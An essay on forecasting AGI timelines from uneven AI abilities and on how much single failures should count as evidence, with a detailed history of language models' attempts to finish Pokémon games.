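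*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this problem with the geometric mean, which multiplies scores together instead of adding them, so one very low score greatly lowers the result. GPT-5 scores 100 for working memory with text, 50 across different media, 25 with images and 0 with sound. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8, and the geometric mean is 1.9. The ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which the usual idea of AGI doesn't allow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same point about Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires an AI to match a well-educated adult across the whole profile of abilities.

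### The weakest skill

If strengths can't make up for weaknesses, the date of AGI depends on the skill that reaches human level last. Suppose that AGI requires five skills, and that the best AI today has them at 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.25 times human level. Suppose also that all five double at the same regular interval. The time until AGI is then

t = d × log₂(1/s)

where s is the level of the weakest skill and d is the doubling time. A skill at 0.25 needs two doublings. If skills double every year, AGI arrives in 2 years, and if they double every five years, it arrives in 10.

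| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| After 1 year (fast) or 5 years (slow) | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| After 2 years (fast) or 10 years (slow) | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The AI goes through the same profiles in both cases, so even a perfect measurement of today's profile could not show which case we are in. It would show which skill is holding the system back and how many doublings remain, but the date also depends on how fast those doublings happen.

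On either view, some skill stays below human level until AGI arrives, and the gap can be larger when progress is fast. Two years before AGI, the weakest skill is at 0.25 in the fast case and about 0.76 in the slow one. Someone who expects AGI soon because progress is rapid should therefore expect quite glaring weaknesses shortly before it arrives. These weaknesses need not be embarrassing, since the last skill to reach human level could be one that people also find hard, but Moravec's paradox and uneven training make it likely that at least some of them will be.

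METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that AI's time horizon for operating a computer by sight was 40 to 100 times shorter than its horizon for software and reasoning, but was growing at a similar rate. A skill whose horizon is 50 times shorter and doubles every four months would reach the leading skills' current level in just under two years. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only every 20 months, and at that rate closing the same gap would take more than nine years. METR concludes that the date of automation will probably depend on progress in "the last skills to be automated", but says it had data on too few weak areas to know whether they usually catch up or stagnate.

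Forecasters who know AI's uneven abilities well can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Khoja co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which scored AI at zero for long-term memory, yet he gives a 50% chance that a public model will score above 95% on the paper's scale by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. He later said newer models had made him more confident. Shortly before Khoja's forecast, Karpathy, who helped to popularise the idea of jaggedness, had said AGI was about a decade away, though he may have meant something different by AGI. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that people's overall views of AI seem to correlate with whether they judge it by its best or worst performances.

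The example simplifies a great deal. Skills have no common scale, and it isn't clear what it would mean for an AI to have a quarter of a person's social judgement. Time horizons are one attempt at a common unit, but METR found that they don't work for every kind of task. For instance, the length of a video hardly predicts how hard questions about it are for a model.

The example also assumes that the weakest skill is improving, but a score of zero stays at zero when doubled. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory, although they came out more than two years apart. Sometimes a zero may only mean that the test is too coarse to detect progress. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models from a three-year period the same task of reproducing a piece of research, which is hard to check automatically. The earliest attempts were so far off that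 an automatic check would have found nothing to grade, but a finer comparison showed steady progress years before any model produced something useful. This is only one task, though, and some researchers believe that at least one necessary skill does not improve at all with current methods. If they are right, no amount of growth in the other four skills will bring AGI closer.

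## How is the weight of a single failure calculated?

How far a failure should shift the odds between short and long timelines depends on how probable the failure was under each. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the examples below use assumed values to show how the calculation works. Readers who disagree with the values can substitute their own.

Suppose a leading AI model is about to play a children's video game, and everyone will hear how it went. The model has a 90% chance of getting badly stuck on the short-timeline view and a 99% chance on the long-timeline view. If it gets stuck, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1, in favor of the long view. A person who began with even odds would then give the long view a probability of 52%, and someone who began at 25% would move to 27%.

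Now suppose the model finishes the game without trouble. The chance of that was 10% on the short view and 1% on the long one.

| Result | Chance on short view | Chance on long view | Likelihood ratio | Long view moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets stuck | 90% | 99% | 1.1 to 1 for long | 52% |
| Finishes | 10% | 1% | 10 to 1 for short | 9% |

Small updates can add up. Seven failures with a ratio of 1.1 would nearly double the odds, and about 24 would cancel out one success. But we can multiply the ratios only if the failures are independent, meaning that on either view one failure doesn't make the next more likely. If a model loses ten games because it can't make out doors, the last nine losses are predictable from the first and add almost no evidence.

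### Conservation of expected evidence

The success weighs so much more than the failure because nearly everyone expected the failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, gives the general rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before we see the evidence, the average of the opinions we might end up with, weighted by how likely we are to end up with each, must equal the opinion we have now. With L for the long view and F for the failure,

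P(L) = P(L | F) × P(F) + P(L | not F) × P(not F)

In the example, a person with even odds thinks there is a 94.5% chance that the model will get stuck, which is halfway between 90% and 99%. The rule then gives

0.945 × 52.4% + 0.055 × 9.1% = 50%

A very likely rise of about 2 points balances an unlikely fall of about 41. If the two didn't balance, the person could predict which way their estimate would move on average, and they should have moved it already.

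People often respond to an embarrassing failure, such as a model getting stuck in a game, by saying that short-timeline forecasters expected it too. That is a good reason to update only a little. But if the failure was nearly certain on both the short-timeline and long-timeline views, and slightly more likely on the long one, its absence would have been strong evidence for short timelines. Anyone who barely updates when the model gets stuck should therefore be ready to update a lot when it finishes the game. The only exception is if the failure was exactly as likely on both views, in which case neither result is evidence about timelines.

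Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. They took an evil life as proof of guilt, but also a good life, because witches try to seem virtuous. They took both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Anyone who followed a single case heard only half of this reasoning and might have found it plausible. Spee heard many cases and noticed that no behaviour could have counted in a woman's favour.

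Someone who explains every AI failure one way and every success another can't learn anything from the results. A sceptic may treat every failure as proof that AI understands nothing and attribute every success to answers memorised in training. An enthusiast may treat every success as progress and every failure as a bug that the next model will fix. Each of these explanations is sometimes correct. For example, models really have seen some benchmark problems in training.

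A failure can be stronger evidence than a success. Suppose that a model has to add up a shopping bill, and that it gets 2% of bills wrong if the short view is right and 6% if the long view is. Success is likely under either view, so a correct sum on a randomly chosen bill favours the short view by only 1.04 to 1, while a wrong one favours the long view by 3 to 1. A silly mistake at a very easy task would therefore be quite good evidence for long timelines if people learned about AI from randomly chosen attempts.

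### Selection effects

Embarrassing failures usually become famous because someone thought they were worth sharing. Suppose that 10,000 people ask the model to add up a bill, and that everyone who gets a wrong answer posts it online. About 200 people will post one if the error rate is 2%, and about 600 if it is 6%. Even at the lower rate, the chance that all 10,000 sums come out right is less than 1 in 10⁸⁷. At least one posted failure is therefore practically certain at either rate, so the likelihood ratio of hearing about one is almost exactly 1. Hearing about a failure doesn't help distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 6%, though it does refute the claim that the model never gets a sum wrong.

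Now suppose that a researcher picks 50 of the attempts at random and finds 3 failures. The likelihood ratio is

(0.06 / 0.02)³ × (0.94 / 0.98)⁴⁷ ≈ 27 × 0.141 ≈ 3.8

in favour of the long view, which takes a person with even odds to 79%. The 3 failures alone would have given 27 to 1, but the 47 successes count too, and they bring the ratio down. If the researcher had found the same 3 failures in a random sample of 150, the result would have favoured the *short* view by about 17 to 1. Failures are hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and people who post screenshots rarely know it.

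In *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander shows that examples can be persuasive even when readers don't know the total they were drawn from. He begins with a long list of news stories about cardiologists, including fraud, sexual harassment and an attempt to have a rival killed. He then says he picked the profession more or less at random, because a cardiologist had recently yelled at him, and knows of no evidence that cardiologists are worse than anyone else. The robbers in the title come from an example by Alyssa Vance. China has over a billion people, so if one in a thousand is a robber, a hostile writer can supply a million true stories of Chinese robbers without showing anything about Chinese people in general. Alexander also cites a poll in which 58% of respondents believed there was a "war on police" in the United States. That year was on course to be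 the second safest for American police since 1887, measured by fatal shootings of officers.

This problem gets worse as more people use AI. If the error rate falls from 6% to 2% while use grows tenfold, the number of failures people could post more than triples. Someone who follows AI through viral posts could easily conclude that AI is getting worse. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* makes a similar argument about news in general. You can learn something about a village of 100 people from ten stories of bad behaviour, but practically nothing about a world of 10 billion. Puzzle designers who keep only the questions that models get wrong also select for failure before the test begins.

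### Filtered evidence

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky explains how to reason about evidence that someone else has selected. The listener should ask how likely the speaker was to make this report, as well as how likely the reported fact was. He imagines a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with each bias equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The listener's conclusion should depend on why the speaker mentioned those three flips.

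Zack M. Davis works out two of the possibilities in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips, however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

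A third possibility is closer to how AI failures reach the public. Suppose the speaker wants exactly three heads to show people and picks them at random from all the heads that came up. This is possible whenever at least three of the ten flips are heads, which happens 99.7% of the time with one coin and 70% with the other. The odds are then only 1.4 to 1, and with more flips they would approach 1 to 1. Davis makes the same point with a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In 10,000 flips it still lands tails about 100 times, which gives plenty of examples to someone who wants to persuade others that it favours tails.

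The economist Paul Milgrom studied this kind of selection in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), which analysed a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misreport them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something, the buyer should assume that it is very unfavourable, and the salesman then does best by disclosing everything. Unlike this buyer, people who read about AI usually can't tell how much has been left out, because they don't know how many attempts were made. But if a company publishes its new model's scores on only nine of the ten tests it used for the last one, readers can see that a score is missing and may reasonably suspect that it was bad.

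Cherry-picked successes deserve as much suspicion as cherry-picked failures. Suppose a company wants a video of its agent planning a complicated holiday without a mistake. The agent manages this on 3% of attempts if the short view is right and on 1% if the long view is. If the company records 1,000 attempts and releases the best, the chance of at least one flawless recording is above 99.99% on both views. The video is then no better as evidence than the screenshot of a wrong sum.

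Some successes remain valuable no matter how many failures came before them. The geometry conjecture that an OpenAI model refuted in May 2026 stays refuted, even if the model failed at a hundred others. But the number of failures affects how strongly the refutation favours short timelines. For a job such as running a shop, the failure rate is most of what matters, because a shop will go out of business if its manager does well only one day in a hundred.

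Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore all unwelcome evidence. People who know a debate well have usually heard their own side's best arguments already. When an opponent produces an awkward fact, it still counts against their view, because they have no reason to assume that unknown facts in their favour balance it.

Selected evidence can support the opposite of the conclusion its selector wanted. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* models a person who hears only selected arguments, and finds that a weak argument for a claim can be a good reason to believe the claim less. If thousands of people looked for AI's worst mistakes and the worst they found was a misplaced comma, we should conclude that AI hardly ever makes serious ones. Because so many people are searching, the existence of an embarrassing failure tells us little, but the severity of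 the worst ones is informative.

### The cost of flexibility

The 90% in the video game example was assumed. In real arguments, people often choose such numbers after they know what happened, when they are tempted to say that the short-timeline view had allowed for it.

Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* shows why a flexible prediction earns less credit when it comes true. Suppose two people predict the last two digits of the price of a bag of walnuts. One gives a 90% chance to 51. The other spreads 90% evenly across the ten numbers in the fifties, giving each 9%. If the digits turn out to be 51, both people predicted this in a sense, but the result favours the precise prediction by 10 to 1. To earn as much credit from every number in the fifties, the vaguer person would have to give each one 90%, and those probabilities would add up to 900%.

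The same thing happens with AI. Suppose that in January three people forecast what share of simple office tasks the best agent will get wrong that December. Two have short timelines, but one of those two is much less willing to commit to a number.

| Share of tasks wrong | Under 1% | 1–5% | 5–20% | 20–50% | Over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short view, precise | 10% | 20% | 60% | 8% | 2% |
| Short view, flexible | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
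| Long view | 2% | 8% | 20% | 45% | 25% |

If the agent gets 10% of the tasks wrong, the result favours the precise short view over the long view by 3 to 1. The flexible forecaster can truthfully say that these failures were within the expected range, but the result doesn't favour their view over the long view, because it was 20% likely on both. If the agent gets 30% wrong, the result favours the long view over the precise forecaster's view by 5.6 to 1, but over the flexible forecaster's by only 2.25 to 1. The flexible forecaster would do well if agents became almost flawless, but there would then be few failures to explain.

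The passage about bungled tasks in *AI 2027* is close to the flexible end, since it gives no failure rate.

People with long timelines can be too flexible as well. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) compares the hypothesis that a coin is fair with the hypothesis that it has two heads. A single tail would refute the two-headed hypothesis, whereas a fair coin could produce any sequence of flips, so five heads in a row favour the two-headed coin by 32 to 1. The claim that AGI is decades away is consistent with almost anything AI might do in 2026, short of AGI itself. People who make that claim without also predicting what AI will still be unable to do in a year deserve little credit when AI fails at something.

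Vague claims have one advantage: they are more likely to be true in the first place. In the walnut example, there are a hundred possible precise predictions and only ten vague ones. If the true prediction is equally likely to be of either kind, each precise prediction starts out a tenth as probable as each vague one, and a price ending in 51 only makes the precise and vague predictions that fit it equally probable. A detailed scenario similarly starts with a low probability and becomes credible only through correct predictions that someone wrote down beforehand.

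### Why the date of the failure matters

The same failure can be almost worthless as evidence one year and quite strong a few years later. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post from around the start of 2025, describes a slow and a fast path to AGI, which it defines as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow path, agents mostly do badly in 2025 and still don't work well after 2030. On the fast path, they have mixed success in 2025 and become widely useful in 2026, though even on this path the author has a hard time imagining AGI before the end of 2028.

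A clumsy agent in 2025 is consistent with both paths, but the author expects models on the fast path to make fewer silly mistakes as they get better at reasoning and using context. The author also argues that if AGI is only a few years away, nearly all of the post's indicators should show major progress in 2026. These indicators include agents that work for hours in open environments and models that are hard to trick.

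Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2030, and each year someone tests whether the best agent can run a small shop without making a ridiculous mistake. The chances of such a mistake might be as follows.

| Year | Short view | Long view | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 95% | 99% | 1.04 to 1 for long | 5 to 1 for short |
| 2027 | 80% | 97% | 1.2 to 1 for long | 6.7 to 1 for short |
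| 2029 | 30% | 95% | 3.2 to 1 for long | 14 to 1 for short |

Someone who gives the long view even odds would raise that to 51% if the mistake happened in 2025, or to 76% if it happened in 2029 instead.

The 30% for 2029 is the number most open to dispute. If AGI arrives through automated AI research, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect, an agent might still run a shop very badly a year beforehand. A forecaster who believes this could say 80% for 2029 as well, and the mistake would then favour the long view by only about 1.2 to 1. That position is legitimate, but the forecaster should take it before 2029. The indicators post also allows that AI might fall short in one or two respects and compensate with superhuman strengths elsewhere. However, slow and unreliable progress on several indicators at once would be strong evidence that AGI is not close.

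The weight of a failure depends on how many years remain until the forecast date, so forecasters who move that date later also change how much past failures seem to matter. If someone who expects AGI in 2027 sees a ridiculous mistake in 2026 and changes their forecast to 2030, the mistake will look unremarkable under the new forecast, but it was still evidence against the old one.

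## What did the Pokémon runs show?

The best-documented embarrassing AI failure was in Pokémon, a children's video game. It went on so long that people with very different views wrote down what they thought it meant well before they knew how it would end.

*Pokémon Red* is a role-playing game for the Game Boy, Nintendo's handheld console of the 1990s. The player walks a character through towns, forests and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them to fight. To finish the game, the player must win badges from eight gym leaders, get through a last cave called Victory Road and beat a final series of champions. In February 2025, after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employee David Hershey began streaming the model's attempts at the game on Twitch.

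At each step, the harness showed Claude a screenshot and text about the game's state, read from the game's memory. Claude reasoned about the situation, often for several paragraphs, then either pressed buttons or picked a spot on the screen for a navigation tool to walk to. For long-term memory, Claude kept notes in files. A second copy of Claude criticised the notes and tried to catch the first one repeating itself. Hershey said he could easily have built a program with a better chance of winning, but he wanted to see what Claude could do with a fairly simple one.

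Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much better at the game than earlier models. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the room where the game begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in 35,000 actions in a test that Anthropic published. Julian Bradshaw (2025), in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, estimated that this many actions took about 140 hours, and put the average person's time to finish the whole game at 26 hours.

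### Lost in Mt. Moon

Mt. Moon is a cave early in the game with a few levels. On the second attempt (the first was little more than a test), Claude needed 78 hours to get through it. The project then gave Claude a better note-taking system, and on the third attempt it spent about 69 hours in and around the cave. It walked in circles, searched solid walls for exits and tried to talk to opponents it had already beaten. A viewer who posts as MrCheeze reported that Claude would write down that it had thoroughly checked the eastern wall and found no way through, then try the wall again the next time it appeared on the screen.

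Sometimes the notes made things worse. The second attempt ended after 35,000 actions because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. MrCheeze, apparently describing the same attempt, wrote that by then the notes were almost entirely false claims about Claude's progress and what it should do next. As a result, Claude kept exploring the southern wall of one city.

Claude behaved most strangely in the third attempt. The cave interrupts Route 4, the road to Cerulean City. Claude knew from its training that Route 4 leads to the city, so it concluded that it could stay on the road and avoid the cave. When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the game sends the player back to the last place that healed them. Claude began making its Pokémon faint on purpose whenever it wandered into the cave, even when it was nearing the exit, so it could go back and look for a path that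 didn't exist. Earlier in the same attempt, it had lost a battle, reappeared outside the cave, decided it must already have got through, and deleted its notes on the route.

Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* called the deliberate fainting one of Claude's "more novel solutions". The fainting stopped when the second copy of Claude recognised the loop and the first one went back through the cave.

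### What people concluded at the time

Bradshaw thought Claude reasoned well over short periods, for example in battles, but lacked *executive function*, the ability to set goals, choose between them and keep track of what is going on. Longer reasoning, tools and external notes had not brought it up to a child's level. He concluded that AGI within two years seemed to require a new paradigm, but that the stream did not show such timelines to be wrong.

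In the comments, he cautioned that there was a reasonable chance AI companies had privately solved executive function. He had once doubted that letting models reason for longer would help them much, and it later turned out that OpenAI already had this working at the time.

Cole Wyeth went further and called the stream "convincing evidence LLMs are far from AGI" (LLMs are large language models, such as Claude). He predicted that some company would eventually solve the game and that many people would then publicly change their minds about AI. He thought they would be wrong to, because by then the training data would contain the whole conversation about how a language model should beat Pokémon, and engineers would have tailored the harness to the game.

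Eva Lu replied that language models looked one algorithmic improvement away from having executive function. They had been bad at careful step-by-step reasoning until developers trained them with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and Lu wouldn't be surprised if researchers solved executive function within a year as well. Wyeth answered that it might take a year, with one stunning insight, or ten years or more, and that there was "no deciding evidence either way". That is hard to reconcile with his first comment, because evidence that is consistent with both one year and ten is not very convincing evidence that AGI is far off.

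Other commenters argued over whether beating the game would mean anything. Carl Feynman pointed out that tasks that AI does badly but not hopelessly are excellent material for reinforcement learning. ChristianKl objected that a model trained on Pokémon would learn to beat Pokémon, but not necessarily to manage its goals anywhere else. Another commenter suggested giving Claude separate helpers for battles, navigation and planning. Wyeth said that engineers would have to design new helpers for every task, so a victory with them would show little about Claude's intelligence.

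Daniel Kokotajlo also commented that Bradshaw's account matched his own impression, and *AI 2027* came out the following month. So he accepted the whole description of the failure but did not see it as a reason to expect AGI much later. If people with short timelines generally expected Claude to play this badly in early 2025, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, and Wyeth's word "convincing" was too strong.

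### Was Claude worse than a child?

In the comments on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, Sam Marks disputed Bradshaw's claim that Claude played worse than a six-year-old would. At eight or nine, Marks had got stuck in the first room of the same game, just as Claude 3.0 Sonnet did. To leave, the player has to stand on a carpet and press down, which isn't obvious. So many children had this trouble that the makers of the 2004 remake, *Pokémon FireRed*, made the carpet stick out from the wall. Marks also quoted players who had mistaken a forest exit for a wall, or had deleted their saved game because all their Pokémon fainted and they thought they had lost.

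He also doubted that the 26 hours described an average person. The figure came from a website where players enter their own completion times. Another commenter, Davidmanheim, pointed out that only keen players who finished the game report their times to such a site, and he suspected that fewer than half of the people who start a game ever finish it. News of AI failures is subject to similar selection effects, but this one makes the humans look better.

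Bradshaw replied that people get confused too but are much better at getting unstuck, because they try new things and learn from their mistakes. He said a six-year-old who kept trying for as long as Claude did would get much further. He conceded the point about the website but thought keen players were a fair comparison, since Claude had read a lot about Pokémon and never stopped playing. Another commenter added that nobody compares AI's programming with that of people who have never programmed.

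Marks answered that as a child he could cry until his mother helped, while Claude wasn't allowed to ask anyone. He later said he would have had little to complain about if Bradshaw had written "nine-year-old". But he wanted to separate vision, memory and executive function, which Bradshaw had partly run together. He guessed that Claude's memory, especially for what it had seen, really was worse than a six-year-old's, but that its executive function might not be bad at all.

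The two sides were partly answering different questions. The 26-hour figure may well be too low, but even if a typical child needed 100 hours for the whole game, 69 hours around one early cave would still be very slow. Marks's stories show that a generally intelligent mind can also get stuck somewhere silly. Claude was more unusual in how long it stayed stuck while repeating the same mistakes.

### How Claude finished the game

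A few forecasters expected the problem to go away quickly. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the question *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) opened on 11 March 2025. At one point, the median answer from five forecasters was 13 July 2025, with only a 4.9% chance that Claude would still not have won by the end of the year. A later copy of the question, with eight forecasters, shows an estimate after the end of 2025.

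Other companies' models finished before Claude. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue*, which is nearly identical to *Red*, in May 2025 after 813 hours and more than 106,000 steps. A prediction market question, *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?*, was settled as yes on 12 June, when a commenter reported that OpenAI's o3 had finished *Red*.

Gemini had more help than Claude. Bradshaw's comparison from that April, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, explains that neither model could read the game's screens well, so Gemini benefited a lot from detailed text labels and a small text map. Bradshaw thought Claude arguably had the better navigation tool. Others disagreed, because Claude's tool could reach only places already on the screen, while a separate copy of Gemini could plan a route halfway across a map.

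Gemini's harness also changed during the run, when the developer added a separate "strategist" model to solve boulder puzzles. Because of this, the creator of another prediction market, *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?*, ruled that the victory didn't count. Rules against that kind of help make sense, because if an engineer sees where a model is stuck and builds a tool to get it past that point, the result measures the engineer's work as well as the model's ability.

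Claude made no further progress in the story for months. Four successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same obstacles faster, then got stuck there. Claude Opus 4.5 got past them in late 2025, spending its steps as follows:

| Part of the game | Steps (approximate) | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Silph Co. | 29,000 | Circled a gym for 8,000 steps without finding the tree to cut |
| Silph Co., an office building | 50,000 | Ignored objects on the floor, including the key it needed |
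| Safari Zone | 8,000 | None serious, though it left behind an item it needed later |
| Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 | Lost track of which switches opened which barriers |

After about 230,000 steps, Opus 4.5 was stuck in Victory Road, where the player must push boulders onto switches. Claude Opus 4.6 replaced it in February 2026 and started the game over. It reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps but then stayed there for months. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the boulder puzzles and finished the game in May 2026, about ten months after the median Metaculus forecast and fifteen months after the stream began.

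The following month, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished *FireRed* using only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with *FireRed* even with such help.

### What improved

Better vision is certainly part of the explanation for the models' progress. Two models that had trouble with the switches in Victory Road got stuck there, while one that could see them clearly got through. In early 2025 the models could not reliably tell doors, trees and people apart. *Research Notes*, a post about running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Red, reports that Claude was awful at using the navigation tool because it couldn't tell which square of the screen was which. By late 2025, Opus 4.5 recognised gyms and shops as soon as they appeared.

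However, Claude often overlooked things that it could have seen, so what looked like poor eyesight was partly poor reasoning and poor memory. While searching for an open path, Opus 4.5 walked past the tree it had to cut, then identified it minutes later on the way back. After hours of looking for a lift, it described a plain grey wall as one. According to a viewer, Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that the switch in Victory Road looked different from the rest of the floor, and even suggested that it might be a switch, but usually dismissed it as decoration. It once wrote down what the switches looked like, which helped with the next puzzle, but then deleted the note while tidying its files.

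Every Claude model in the series relied on notes for memory, but the notes got better. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, by qingze, cites Anthropic's comparison of two models' notes after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had 10 files sorted into folders, including one that listed lessons from its own mistakes, and had earned three badges. When Opus 4.5 discovered late in the game that it had left an item in the Safari Zone, it followed its notes straight back there.

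Good notes also make bad ones more harmful, because the model relies on its notes. qingze describes a small open model that wrote "All movement directions fail" and then followed this note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns. A single false note could likewise delay Opus 4.5 for days.

Claude's strategy improved more unevenly. Opus 4.7 was quicker than the earliest models to notice when something wasn't working and try something else. That helped within a puzzle, but it also led the model to abandon caves it could have finished, only to walk all the way back later. One boulder puzzle took it nearly a day because it was slow to keep pushing the boulder in the right direction. It was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches a Pokémon to dig its way out of caves. Earlier models had used that item when they were stuck, undoing their progress each time. But after losing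 narrowly to the final opponent, Opus 4.7 remembered to buy healing items before the next attempt, a kind of simple preparation that earlier models had often failed at.

The harness changed too, so step counts are at best roughly comparable. Joshua Levine quotes the project's list of changes for Opus 4.5, which included making the navigation tool avoid floor tiles that spin the player around and waiting for the spinning to stop before taking the next screenshot. Those changes made one hideout easier, where earlier models had been stuck for months. Opus 4.7 could zoom in on parts of the screen, save pictures for later and press more buttons in one step. But the project had also removed some help, including the second copy of Claude that looked for loops, and Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in.

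Running old and new models in the same harness would be a clean experiment, but a full run takes weeks and is expensive. Gemini's runs come close to that experiment. After criticism of Gemini's elaborate harness, the developer gradually removed parts of it, and by spring 2026 Gemini had finished the game with a harness roughly comparable to Claude's, although it could still write its own programs to find routes. Extra help therefore explains much of why Gemini finished a year before Claude, but not why both eventually finished with less help.

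### Had the models memorised the game?

People have been publishing guides to *Pokémon Red* for decades, and language models' training data includes them. Claude's runs contain many signs of this, as later versions had learned roughly where caves end, which items matter and the order of the story's events. The first successful Gemini run got past Cerulean City partly because the model had learned that the way out was behind a tree on the east side, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently hadn't.

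The most careful test was qingze's attempt to repeat Anthropic's result with Fable 5. Anthropic had not published its harness, step count or number of attempts. qingze wrote a harness of about 800 lines that gave the model one screenshot and its own notes each turn, with no other information about the game. After every 20 turns, the model summarised what had happened and lost access to the older screenshots. The game was a Chinese fan translation of *FireRed*, and qingze told the model not to rely on anything it remembered about Pokémon.

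Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40, and was on the way to Mt. Moon when it reached the 2,000-turn limit. This supports the first part of Anthropic's claim, but seven badges and all the notorious caves remained. qingze estimates that a complete run would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars at most, if the model kept up its pace.

qingze then read the model's reasoning. At turn 78 Fable 5 wrote a plan to fetch an item called Oak's Parcel from a shop in the next city. The game did not mention the parcel until turn 219. The model also predicted which Pokémon its rival would choose, and later recognised a minor opponent by his opening line and tried to recall his team. The screen was in Chinese, but the model's notes used the English names of towns and characters throughout. Telling the model to ignore its memory hadn't worked, and it is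 hard to see how it could. A player who knows nothing about Pokémon would not know which bar on the screen shows a creature's health either.

For comparison, qingze ran Fable 5 on *Pokémon Crystal*, a later game set in a different region, also in Chinese. It never got past the first road in 763 turns and three restarts, although it understood that ledges can only be jumped in one direction, searched for gaps in them and recorded its failures. In *FireRed*, it had crossed the first road both ways and delivered the parcel by turn 278. qingze concludes that the model plays well where its memory of the game is detailed.

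That is plausible, but one run of each game can't establish it. The first road in *Crystal* may simply be harder to read from a screenshot. GPT-5.1 had finished *Crystal* in late 2025 in under 9,500 steps, taking about three times as long as a person, but its harness included a map that filled in as the model explored. So a model can finish the game without having memorised its details, although the lack of them may matter more when it has only screenshots.

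Memorised guides also can't account for the whole improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had read about *Pokémon Red* too, and its knowledge of Route 4 convinced it that there was a way around the cave. Later models seem to have known the game in more detail, but they also had to make better use of what they knew. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it trained any of them specifically on Pokémon, but the gradual improvement from one model to the next gives no sign that it did.

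### Newer games as tests

The natural remedy is to test models on a game with fewer guides. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on Slay the Spire, a card game in which the layout and the available cards change with every attempt. Letting the models keep notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. Guides to Slay the Spire exist too, but they don't contain the layout of a particular attempt.

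*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, checks its author's January forecasts. One gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training and with a harness no more helpful than Claude's. By August the author considered this achieved because Fable 5 had finished *FireRed* in about 50 hours.

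The author also argues that Claude learned the game more efficiently than a child would. A child's brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, while a leading model needs around 4 × 10¹¹ to produce one token, so a model would have to write 2,500 tokens per second to use as much computation as the child. But this comparison leaves out the computation used in training, when the model read the guides, and most ten-year-olds begin the game without having read any.

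A second forecast was harder for a model to meet by relying on what it had memorized. It gave a 20% chance that AI, using a general-purpose harness and without having trained on guides, would win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. In August, AI was still far from that level. Even with a harness built for the game, agents won 6 of 10 attempts at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. Unfamiliar games, including those in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle benchmark, are a better test of whether a model can learn as it plays.

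### How the early readings fared

Bradshaw's suggestion that AGI within two years would need a new paradigm is still open, since the two years run until March 2027. But finishing the game did not need one, as far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell. *On getting unstuck* finds no clear moment when Claude went from stumbling around to winning. Memory, spatial reasoning and attention all improved gradually until they were just good enough. Models with the same basic kind of memory later finished the game, so the days Claude spent stuck in Mt. Moon were weaker evidence of a missing faculty than they appeared in March 2025, though the inference was reasonable at the time.

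Lu was about right on timing, as Claude finished the game fourteen months after the exchange, but no single algorithmic improvement seems to have been responsible. Finishing the game also does not show that Claude now has executive function in general. Opus 4.7 still wandered off in the middle of puzzles it could solve, and this weakness would show again in a job where such lapses had worse consequences than they do in Pokémon.

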